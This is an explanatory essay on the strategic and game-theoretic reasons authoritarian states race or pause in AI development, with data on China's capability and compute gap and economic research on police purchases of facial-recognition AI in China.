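# Why authoritarian states join or leave international AI races

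## What it means for an authoritarian state to race

In an AI race, states speed up their development of artificial intelligence because they fear that a rival will reach new capabilities first. A state is authoritarian if its citizens cannot remove the government through free and fair elections, whether a party, a monarch, the military or one person leads it. The main competitors in AI are the United States and China, and China is the only authoritarian state whose models come close to the best in the world. Russia, the Gulf monarchies, Iran and North Korea want some of the benefits of AI but do not build models that good.

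A government is racing when it spends more on AI, builds sooner or tests less than it otherwise would because of what it believes another state is doing. A government that pays for hospital software because it expects the software to be useful is not racing, since it would do so even if no other country existed. Outsiders can rarely tell these motives apart, because the same data centre serves both. The motive still matters, because a government that builds out of fear of a rival has much more reason to slow down when the rival does than one that builds for its own purposes.

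China's government rejects the word "race". After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September 2026, *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (Paraná, 2026) reported that both presidents had said their countries should draw on their respective strengths and not guard against each other. The article is a signed opinion piece in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, not a government statement. Paraná argues that talk of a race helps to produce one, because acceleration looks rational to both sides if each assumes that any restraint lets the other pull ahead. American restrictions then push China towards self-reliance, and Chinese advances persuade Washington to restrict more. Paraná calls this a technological security dilemma, which is close to what most writers mean by a race.

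In *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) also objects to the word "race", because a ranking hides what Chinese systems can already do. A model that can run a cyber campaign by itself endangers the United States even if an American model is better.

### Three competitions under one name

The term "the AI race" often covers three competitions. The first is over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The second is over military uses of AI in weapons, intelligence, command and cyber operations. The third is over adoption, the spread of AI through factories, hospitals, offices and government departments. A state can race in one competition but not another because they have different requirements. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Software that helps a drone recognise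 a target can run on a small, cheap chip. Adoption depends on low prices and on firms willing to change how they work.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that strengthens many industries. According to Chan, they are running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and robotics, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most intellectual work. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk of reaching general intelligence. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also finds that the competing countries have different strategies.

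Chan's testimony cannot establish how much of this Beijing chose. Chan attributes it both to Chinese firms' lack of compute and capital and to the government's other priorities. If China had plentiful chips, it would pursue frontier AI much harder if shortage is the main cause, but would put most of the new chips to work in industry if priorities are.

Which country leads in AI adoption depends on whether one measures use or revenue. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model in the 30 days to early October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models. But *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and analysis from the American research group Epoch AI, estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

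The three competitions affect one another. Remler points out that economic growth, military modernisation and surveillance all draw on the same research, talent and compute. A state that gives up on the frontier may therefore lose ground in other areas. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, reduce that loss because a government with no frontier laboratory can adapt a strong model that somebody else paid to train.

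### Who rules, and what the rulers fear

"Authoritarian" covers states with little else in common. China has 1.4 billion people and a vast manufacturing base. The United Arab Emirates is small and rich and relies on foreign workers, while North Korea is poor and isolated. A finding about China may not apply to the others.

Political scientists usually sort authoritarian regimes by who holds power. Communist parties rule China and Vietnam. Royal families rule Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the army took power in Myanmar in 2021. In a personalist regime, such as Russia under Vladimir Putin, the party, army and ruling family do little to constrain the leader. Some regimes mix these types. Xi Jinping has gathered so much authority that China is less purely a party regime than it was twenty years ago. North Korea has a party and a powerful army, but one family controls both. Iran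 fits none of the types well, because clerics vet candidates for elected office and the Revolutionary Guards have their own military power and wealth.

All of these governments care about regime survival, which means keeping the ruling group in power despite threats from popular revolt, insiders and foreign enemies. Protesters drove out Tunisia's president in 2011, Zimbabwe's army and ruling party pushed out Robert Mugabe in 2017, and an American-led invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq in 2003. Since 1945, insiders have removed more dictators than popular revolts or foreign armies have. Guarding against one danger can worsen another. A strong, unified army deters invaders but could also more easily stage a coup, so some rulers split their forces into rival services and accept that they will fight less well.

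A policy can serve the ruler and harm the country. Suppose V is the country's wealth and strength, and p is the ruler's chance of staying in office. The country does best when V is highest, but a self-interested ruler tries to maximize p × V. If a reform would raise V from 100 to 110 but cut p from 0.95 to 0.80, the ruler's expected value would fall from 95 to 88, so the ruler would refuse it. If a crackdown would lower V from 100 to 90 but raise p from 0.80 to 0.95, the ruler's expected value would rise from 80 to 85.5, so the ruler would choose it even though the country would be worse off. These numbers are invented, and the calculation understates the ruler's reasons to refuse the reform, because a fallen dictator may face prison or death as well as the loss of office.

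China's government already accepts extra work for every Chinese AI developer in exchange for control. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require systems to "reflect socialist core values", and developers must pass a security assessment before they offer a product to the public, as Remler describes. Unrestricted access to foreign models would probably help Chinese scientists and firms, but it would also give citizens political information that the censors do not control.

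### Degrees of joining

States can join an AI race to different degrees. The highest degree is to be a frontier developer, which sets the pace and pays the full cost of doing so. Only the United States holds that position. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 has been American.

A close follower, which today means China, trains its own large models some months behind the leader. Following costs less than leading, partly because a follower can learn what works from published research and partly because it can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The savings can be large. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But a follower that relies on distillation needs access to the leader's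 models. Chan thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress, and points to original work in Chinese technical papers.

The Emirates are the clearest example of a state buying foreign systems. Abu Dhabi has trained its own open models, the Falcon series, but its larger plans depend on American chips and partners. Russia is a military user. Its companies make chatbots for the Russian-language market, but the war in Ukraine has concentrated its effort on drones and other battlefield systems. North Korea comes closest to staying out. It has no known model of international standing and keeps most of its people off the open internet, though its hackers use AI tools and its state media have shown Kim Jong Un at tests of drones said to use AI.

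A state withdraws when it deliberately moves down this scale by stopping, capping or slowing its pursuit of frontier AI, alone or with others. Outsiders will struggle to tell whether any state below the top has withdrawn or failed to keep up.

### Where the main states stand in December 2026

Estimates of China's distance from the frontier range from two months to eight. Epoch AI's index, using data to about the end of 2025, gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind (CAISI 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, roughly equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December, a lag of six months. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the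 strongest open-weight model at its release, so the gap between the best open-weight and closed models is also a rough guide to China's lag. Epoch AI puts that gap at four months on average in 2026.

Chinese sources give smaller figures. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap is two to three months. The same article cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year.

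The percentages and the months conflict less than they seem to, because many tests are now too easy to separate strong models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91.4 per cent of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. But on an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1. The unpublished test deserves more weight because developers cannot train towards questions they have never seen. The gap is similar in cyber operations. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports a study in which Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2.

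Released Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year, and by more on the hardest work. The gap may be growing. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses its access to chips abroad.

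The gap is far wider in compute. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts China's share of ownership even lower, at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, which is less than the share of any one of the biggest American cloud companies. The ownership figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's total, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so China's true capacity is quite uncertain. Chinese firms also rent chips in other countries, which a US licensing rule has restricted since 19 November.

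China's domestic chip production will not close the gap in AI compute with the United States soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion. The site has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one. Chan told the committee that Alibaba intends to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned $650 billion for 2026 alone.

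No comparable measurements exist for the other authoritarian states, and the table places them only roughly.

| State | Who rules | Frontier models | Military use | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Party, with one dominant leader | About half a year behind | High priority | Central aim of policy |
| Russia | One leader | Domestic models, well behind | Heavy, in Ukraine | Held back by sanctions |
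| Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Royal families | Some national models, foreign chips | Mostly imported systems | Large state investment |
| Iran | Clerics and Revolutionary Guards | None near the frontier | Drones and cyber operations | Held back by sanctions |
| North Korea | One family | None known | Hacking, drone tests | Slight |

The Gulf states have the money to advance in the AI race, but they depend on suppliers and on peace. Epoch AI estimates that about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that governments outside the United States backed in the national interest. Companies seem to own most of these projects, and many are in democracies. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI and slow data centre construction without derailing the worldwide expansion of compute.

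## How the stakes of losing shape the choice to race or pause

A government that trails in AI can hurry and increase the risk of an accident, or take its time and increase the risk that its rival wins. Its choice depends on how bad it thinks each outcome would be. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, provides a way to compare the two outcomes on one scale. Most formal models of AI races concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all valuable tasks, because losing that race could have the worst consequences. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which international relations go "from anarchy to hierarchy" because one state gains a decisive advantage over the others.

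### From rival teams to rival states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the team's safety level. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − E if a rival builds a safe AI, where E is the enmity between teams.

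Suppose there are two teams, capability ranges from 0 to 1, and nobody knows how capable either team is. E measures how much each team minds losing. If E is 1, each team does best with a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If E is 0.5, both teams take every precaution and the chance is zero. The technology and the teams' skills are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from how much the teams mind losing.

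Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, adapted this idea to two states that must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but anyone can check the mathematics. The model has five quantities:

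- The capability gap, Δ, is the lead of the state that is ahead (the frontrunner) over the state that is behind (the laggard). Zero means that they are level.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, covers how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. If σ is close to zero, even a small lead guarantees victory. A larger σ gives the laggard a better chance.
- The winner's advantage, W, is how much worse it is to lose safely than to win safely. It runs from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
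- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm to both states if the winner builds an AI that it cannot control. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means that the harm is twice as large as the value of winning.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which leaves a racing winner with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

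If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. The laggard's chance is 1 − P. A state that races while the other pauses improves its odds. If its chance was p, it becomes

p / (p + (1 − p) × exp(−B)), with B = (1 − s)/σ.

Each state then compares its expected payoffs:

(chance of winning) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + (chance of losing) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

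Here s is the state's safety level and r is its rival's. The first bracket covers a win by the state, and the second covers a win by the rival. Either win may be safe or catastrophic.

In this model, the contest continues even if both states pause. One of them still wins, slowly and with complete safety, so the laggard can pause, suffer no catastrophe and still lose.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because a catastrophe would do too much harm. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than it fears a loss of control over AI. In Trust, each state would pause if it were sure the other would, but would race if it expected the other to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

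### A worked example

Let Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2. Then Δ/σ = 1, and the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731. The laggard's is 0.269. Racing is worth B = 0.15/0.2 = 0.75, and exp(−0.75) = 0.472. If the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, its chance rises to

0.269 / (0.269 + 0.731 × 0.472) = 0.438.

The laggard has gained 0.169 in its chance of winning, and winning is better than losing by W, so the benefit of racing is 0.169 × W. Against that, a racing laggard that wins has a 15 per cent chance of turning a payoff of 1 into −C. The expected cost is 0.438 × 0.15 × (1 + C), or 0.0657 × (1 + C). The laggard pauses if the cost is at least as large as the benefit:

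0.0657 × (1 + C) ≥ 0.169 × W, so C ≥ 2.57 × W − 1.

With W = 1, the laggard pauses only if C is at least 1.57, but this threshold falls to 0.29 with W = 0.5.

| Cost of lost control (C) at which a state pauses | W = 1 | W = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner, if the laggard pauses | Any | Any |
| Frontrunner, if the laggard races | 0.70 | Any |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner pauses | 1.57 | 0.29 |
| Laggard, if the frontrunner races | 3.63 | 1.31 |

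Suppose C = 1, so losing control is as bad, compared with getting nothing, as winning is good. With W = 1, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard expects 0.269 from pausing and 0.438 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.306 from racing, so it races, an outcome called Subversion. The chance of catastrophe is 0.438 × 0.15, or 6.6 per cent. With W = 0.5, the laggard also gets half a point whenever it loses safely. Pausing is then worth 0.269 + 0.731 × 0.5 = 0.634 and racing 0.306 + 0.562 × 0.5 = 0.588. Both states pause and the chance of catastrophe falls to zero, although neither fears losing control more than before.

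The laggard is also less willing to pause when it is further behind. With W = 1, its threshold for joining a pause is 0.76 if the states are level and 2.35 if Δ is 0.6. A state that is far behind will probably lose if it is careful, so it gives up little by racing. Less uncertainty also makes the laggard less willing to pause. Lowering σ to 0.1 while keeping Δ at 0.2 raises the threshold from 1.57 to 3.56, because racing then improves the laggard's odds much more.

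No one knows how to convert China's lag of about half a year into a value of Δ, and no one has measured W or C for any government. The example can therefore show whether increasing each quantity favors racing or pausing, but it can't be used to forecast what Beijing will do.

### When defeat would end the regime

Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single player with one set of interests. An autocrat's interests can differ from the country's, and the extension of the model below, which is not theirs, allows for that.

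Suppose the laggard country would get half the value of victory if it lost safely. It would buy the winner's medicines and use the winner's software, but have less influence. For the country, W = 0.5. The ruler agrees, but also thinks that defeat might bring down the regime, and puts no value on a future out of office. If d is the ruler's estimate of the probability that the regime would fall, W for the ruler is 0.5 + 0.5 × d. In the example with C = 1, the laggard races once W passes 0.78, so the ruler races if d is above about 56 per cent, even though the country would do better to pause.

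A rival with far better AI could defeat an authoritarian ruler without invading, by breaking into the security services' networks, making the ruler's weapons useless or giving the ruler's opponents the means to organise. Citizens and generals might also blame the ruler for losing.

A ruler who expects prison or death after losing may assign defeat a negative payoff. Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory, but they leave the case aside. A less extreme ruler might regard losing power and losing control of AI as equally bad. Both outcomes would then have a payoff of −C, making W equal to 1 + C. In the worked example, the benefit of racing becomes 0.169 × (1 + C) and the harm remains 0.0657 × (1 + C), so the benefit is larger whatever C is. Persuading this ruler that uncontrolled AI would be terrible would not change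 the decision to race, because the ruler already considers defeat just as terrible.

An autocrat also has reasons to be cautious. An uncontrolled AI would end the regime too, and a ruler who feels secure has much to lose and less to gain from winning. C might therefore be higher for the ruler than for the country.

W also depends on who is likely to win, so authoritarian government alone does not produce a high W. The Gulf royal families have American protection and buy American chips, so an American victory might do them little harm. The rulers of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea regard the United States as an adversary and have more reason to think its victory would threaten them.

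#### What rivals say about winning

The likely winner's statements about authoritarian government may affect how dangerous losing looks to an authoritarian state. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, writes in its policy paper *2028* (2026), "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." It wants Washington to tighten chip controls and stop Chinese firms from distilling American models, and thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In its preferred scenario for 2028, American AI runs the world economy, Chinese AI firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies, and the United States has much more leverage over Beijing.

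Anthropic says it respects the Chinese people, hopes for peaceful relations and worries about powerful authoritarian systems. It does not call for the Communist Party's removal, but a party leader who reads the paper will find very little reassurance for the party itself, as opposed to the Chinese people.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make this objection to an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted democracies to use AI to gain military superiority, and hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union broke up. Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives the Chinese and Russian states good reason to fear for their security, and that these states might even risk a limited attack to stop an American project. In the model, such language raises W.

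No one knows how much American rhetoric influences China's choice to race. In 2017, four years before Anthropic existed, China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, so American rhetoric did not start its programme. Chinese leaders would have reason to fear American superiority even if no American company talked about it. They probably learn more about American intentions from export controls than from essays.

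Anthropic answers that an authoritarian lead would be worse. Dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests, and those people can refuse. AI could do much of that work, and a regime that no longer depended on human enforcers might be very hard to remove. Anthropic says that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and that it exports these tools to other autocrats. If this is right, a frontrunner that gave up its lead to reassure Beijing could help make repression permanent.

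Anthropic also argues that a large lead is good for safety. When two countries are nearly tied, companies have more reason to skip tests, and governments have more reason to delay regulation. On this view, talks with China would go best if the United States were far ahead.

The model supports only part of that argument. If the gap Δ widens from 0.2 to 0.6, a laggard that races against a pausing frontrunner wins about 10 per cent of the time instead of 44, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 6.6 per cent to 1.4. But the laggard becomes harder to bring into a pause, because its threshold rises to 2.35. The extra safety also depends on the frontrunner using its lead to slow down, because if both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent however wide the gap is.

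In Anthropic's preferred scenario, nobody pauses and the American lead keeps growing. Amodei has since called for slower development. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in September he proposed "pacing the frontier" to give safety research time to catch up, and that the heads of other American AI companies supported him. Slowing down while keeping a secure lead would make the United States less likely to cause an accident, but it would not reassure a ruler whose main fear is that the United States will win.

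### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many people who think a race is unavoidable describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. States in this position will break an agreement to pause unless they face a penalty for doing so. Others describe the race as a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or coordination game, in which each state wants to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. In that case, states will keep an agreement as long as each is confident that the other is keeping it, so the main difficulty is verification.

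*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety loses security if its rival does not, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula leaves out catastrophe, on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a later one. Because of this omission, countries gain nothing from caution in the model, and the dilemma is bound to follow.

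Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include both dangers. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, has two identical countries that choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach artificial general intelligence gets A and the second gets B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

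(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a coordination game if c is larger. Suppose that A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 1.2. These numbers are invented, and the report does not estimate real ones. Despite its title, the report does not claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma.

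In the RAND model, a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, because both will suffer the harm c anyway. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a frontrunner may pause alone, because only the winner's safety level determines the risk and the frontrunner will probably win. The two models therefore imply different choices for a careful leader with a reckless rival. The RAND assumption fits dangers that any hasty programme creates, such as a war or the theft of a dangerous model, while the assumption of Roussel and colleagues fits the danger of a single system escaping control.

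Katzke and Futerman defend the trust dilemma by starting from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overthrow their own government. A state that accepts the assumption should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back, 1 each if both build, and 2 for a state that builds alone while the other gets 0.

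The payoffs assume that building alone is much worse than mutual restraint, which the prisoner's-dilemma side disputes. A government confident in its engineers might value building alone at 15, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman also accept that a trust dilemma can end in a race. They imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If it regards Chinese domination and human extinction as equally bad, it will build.

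*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does. This happens when the chance of losing control of the AI is above V / (V + D), where V is the value of winning with a safe AI and D is the harm from losing control. The threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. The post points out that the formula does not include the harm from losing to a rival, so fear of defeat cannot turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, however strong it is.

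This seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, in whose model the laggard's choice to race or pause depends on W. The two models disagree because they define a pause differently. In the LessWrong post, nothing happens if neither state builds, so neither state loses. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two pausing states keep building safely until one wins, and in the worked example the laggard has a 73 per cent chance of losing. A ruler who dreads defeat could therefore accept a real halt much more easily than a careful slowdown that leaves the United States ahead.

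Even when a pause is a complete halt, fear of defeat affects how confident a state must be that its rival will pause too. With the post's payoffs of V = 1 and D = 9 and a 20 per cent chance of losing control, a state for which losing to the rival is worth −1 should pause if it thinks the rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is worth −3, the threshold rises to 62 per cent. The post does not calculate these thresholds, but they follow from its payoffs. An autocrat with more to fear from defeat would want stronger proof that the other side had stopped.

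The two names therefore describe different beliefs about the same race. Someone who thinks that lost control is unlikely, or no worse than defeat, will see a prisoner's dilemma, while someone who thinks it fairly likely and far worse than defeat will see a trust dilemma. Two governments could disagree, and one would then be waiting for reassurance from a rival that had no intention of stopping.

### What the simplest models leave out

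Most of these models give each state one move, but real governments watch each other and change course. Abraham and colleagues also study a version with many rounds, any of which might bring general intelligence. Until it arrives, each country earns returns from ordinary AI. Caution is easier to sustain if those returns are good under the baseline programme and general intelligence seems far off, because a country that accelerates then risks years of steady gains for a small chance of an early win. This could help explain why a government would prioritise using AI in factories and hospitals over developing frontier systems. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could also make cooperation possible.

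In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two competitors can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises steadily as safety research improves, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced competitor is above it. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they keep roughly to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. The competitors are companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

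In this model, the risk depends on the most advanced system in existence, so a follower can race to catch up without adding to the danger. While the leader waits for safety research, the follower keeps racing until it catches up, and then both slow down. An American government that wanted to slow frontier development in this way would have to let China catch up, which Anthropic wants to prevent.

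Patience also makes pacing easier in the model, because a patient competitor cares more about the profits that a disaster would destroy. This suggests that a secure ruling party planning thirty years ahead would be more willing to slow down than a dictator who fears a coup next spring. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss regimes, and the inference assumes that a ruler's expected time in office determines how much the ruler cares about the future.

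Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether secrecy makes a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. In their example with two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if everyone can see everyone's capability, because a team that finds a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a competitor can build up a lead before the other notices. Their result is probably the better guide to China and the United States, which can respond to each other's moves, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' game can't respond after the first move.

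*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that players who fall behind take more risks. Under the game's payoffs, if players must choose once between always being safe and always being unsafe, mutual unsafe play is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is below about 52 per cent. From there up to 92 per cent, mutual safety is also stable, and above that it is the only stable outcome. These percentages depend on payoffs that the experimenters chose, and players in an experiment are not responsible for a country.

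A government is also not a single player. Roussel and colleagues mention American elections, which can make a president prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. In China, party leaders, the army, provincial governments and private companies all have their own reasons to build AI. The models also have only two sides. A third state could continue while the first two paused, and Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

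Anthropic expects a continuing contest that neither side wins permanently, and objects to the idea of a finish line. If the loser can recover, W is lower than in most models of superintelligence, and the laggard has less reason to gamble.

The level of risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. Those surveys make 15 per cent reasonable, but many other figures would fit them too. In the worked example with W = 1, a racing state with a 5 per cent risk would join a frontrunner's pause only if C were at least 2.23. With a 30 per cent risk, C would need to be at least 0.89.

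Governments act on their own estimates of these numbers, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising. Their evidence is mostly Western and includes an open letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. This evidence doesn't show how leaders who face no elections view losing control. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, is more relevant because China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates signed it, though it did not require them to slow down.

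## Surveillance and repression as a source of demand for AI

Authoritarian rulers would want some kinds of AI even if they had no foreign rivals. Software that recognises faces, reads messages and ranks citizens by risk could help a government stay in power, and a ruler who fears revolt more than foreign competition may value this use of AI above any other. Research on China shows that protests lead the police to buy AI. It is less clear that this gives a government a reason to race, because police software has to work on the country's own citizens but doesn't have to be better than another country's.

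### A loop between unrest and innovation

Economists have usually thought that dictatorships are bad at innovation, because inventors fear that the state will take what they earn and rulers fear that change will weaken them. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue in *AI-tocracy* that AI may be an exception. They propose a loop in which unrest leads Chinese police to buy facial recognition, the purchases reduce later unrest, and the companies that win the contracts write more software, which strengthens the regime further.

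They tested this by joining several sets of records. From a database of world news, they identified 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, covering protests, public demands and threats. They also collected nearly three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. Chinese companies must register new software with the government, so they used the register to see what 7,837 facial-recognition firms had produced.

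Beraja and colleagues tracked unrest and police purchases of facial recognition each quarter by prefecture, the level of government below the province. When unrest in a prefecture rose by about 18 episodes (one standard deviation), its police bought about 0.7 more facial recognition contracts in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). The average prefecture signed 1.7 a quarter.

This correlation could mislead, since a fast-growing city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. To isolate the effect of unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather. When people are protesting somewhere in China, thunder or poor visibility in a particular prefecture affects whether people protest there too, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements and their combinations, and the researchers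 then considered only the unrest that these predicted. The effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the estimate depends on how the procedure randomly divides the data, and the median across 100 different divisions was 0.24. Weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, which supports the idea that weather affects purchases through protest.

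One test of whether the purchases worked compared unrest across prefectures with different amounts of police AI when the weather favoured unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation rise in the weather-driven risk raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same rise in risk raised unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras together cut the effect by more than half, although cameras alone did not suppress unrest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no significant difference, so the greater calm of modern, well-run cities probably does not explain the result.

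The evidence for this suppression is weaker than the evidence for the purchases. AI reduced the effect of conditions that favoured unrest, but made almost no difference in ordinary conditions. The simplest estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level, but reaches it once the analysis controls for differences in population. News reports may also miss more protests where surveillance is heavy. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so missing reports are unlikely to explain the whole effect.

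After a firm won its first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent, and about five of them were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not measurably lose out.

Beraja and colleagues caution that most of the new products were small advances. They do not think that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main reason for its progress in AI.

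### How police data reaches commercial products

A facial-recognition system learns from examples, and a police force can supply far more of them than a private company could gather. Its cameras film millions of people in different light and from different angles, and its files can connect faces with names. A company that works with this data can improve its algorithms, then use them in a product for shops or offices. The police lose nothing, because commercial use does not use up the data. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) describes such data as a subsidy that the state provides as information instead of money.

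Contracts also bring money and political connections, so growth after a contract does not prove that data caused it. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared firms whose first contract came from the police with firms whose first contract came from another public body in a prefecture with as much unrest. The police contractors produced about ten more products over two years than the other firms, and more than half of these were commercial. They also wrote more software for storing and managing data, which firms would need if they had received large amounts of it.

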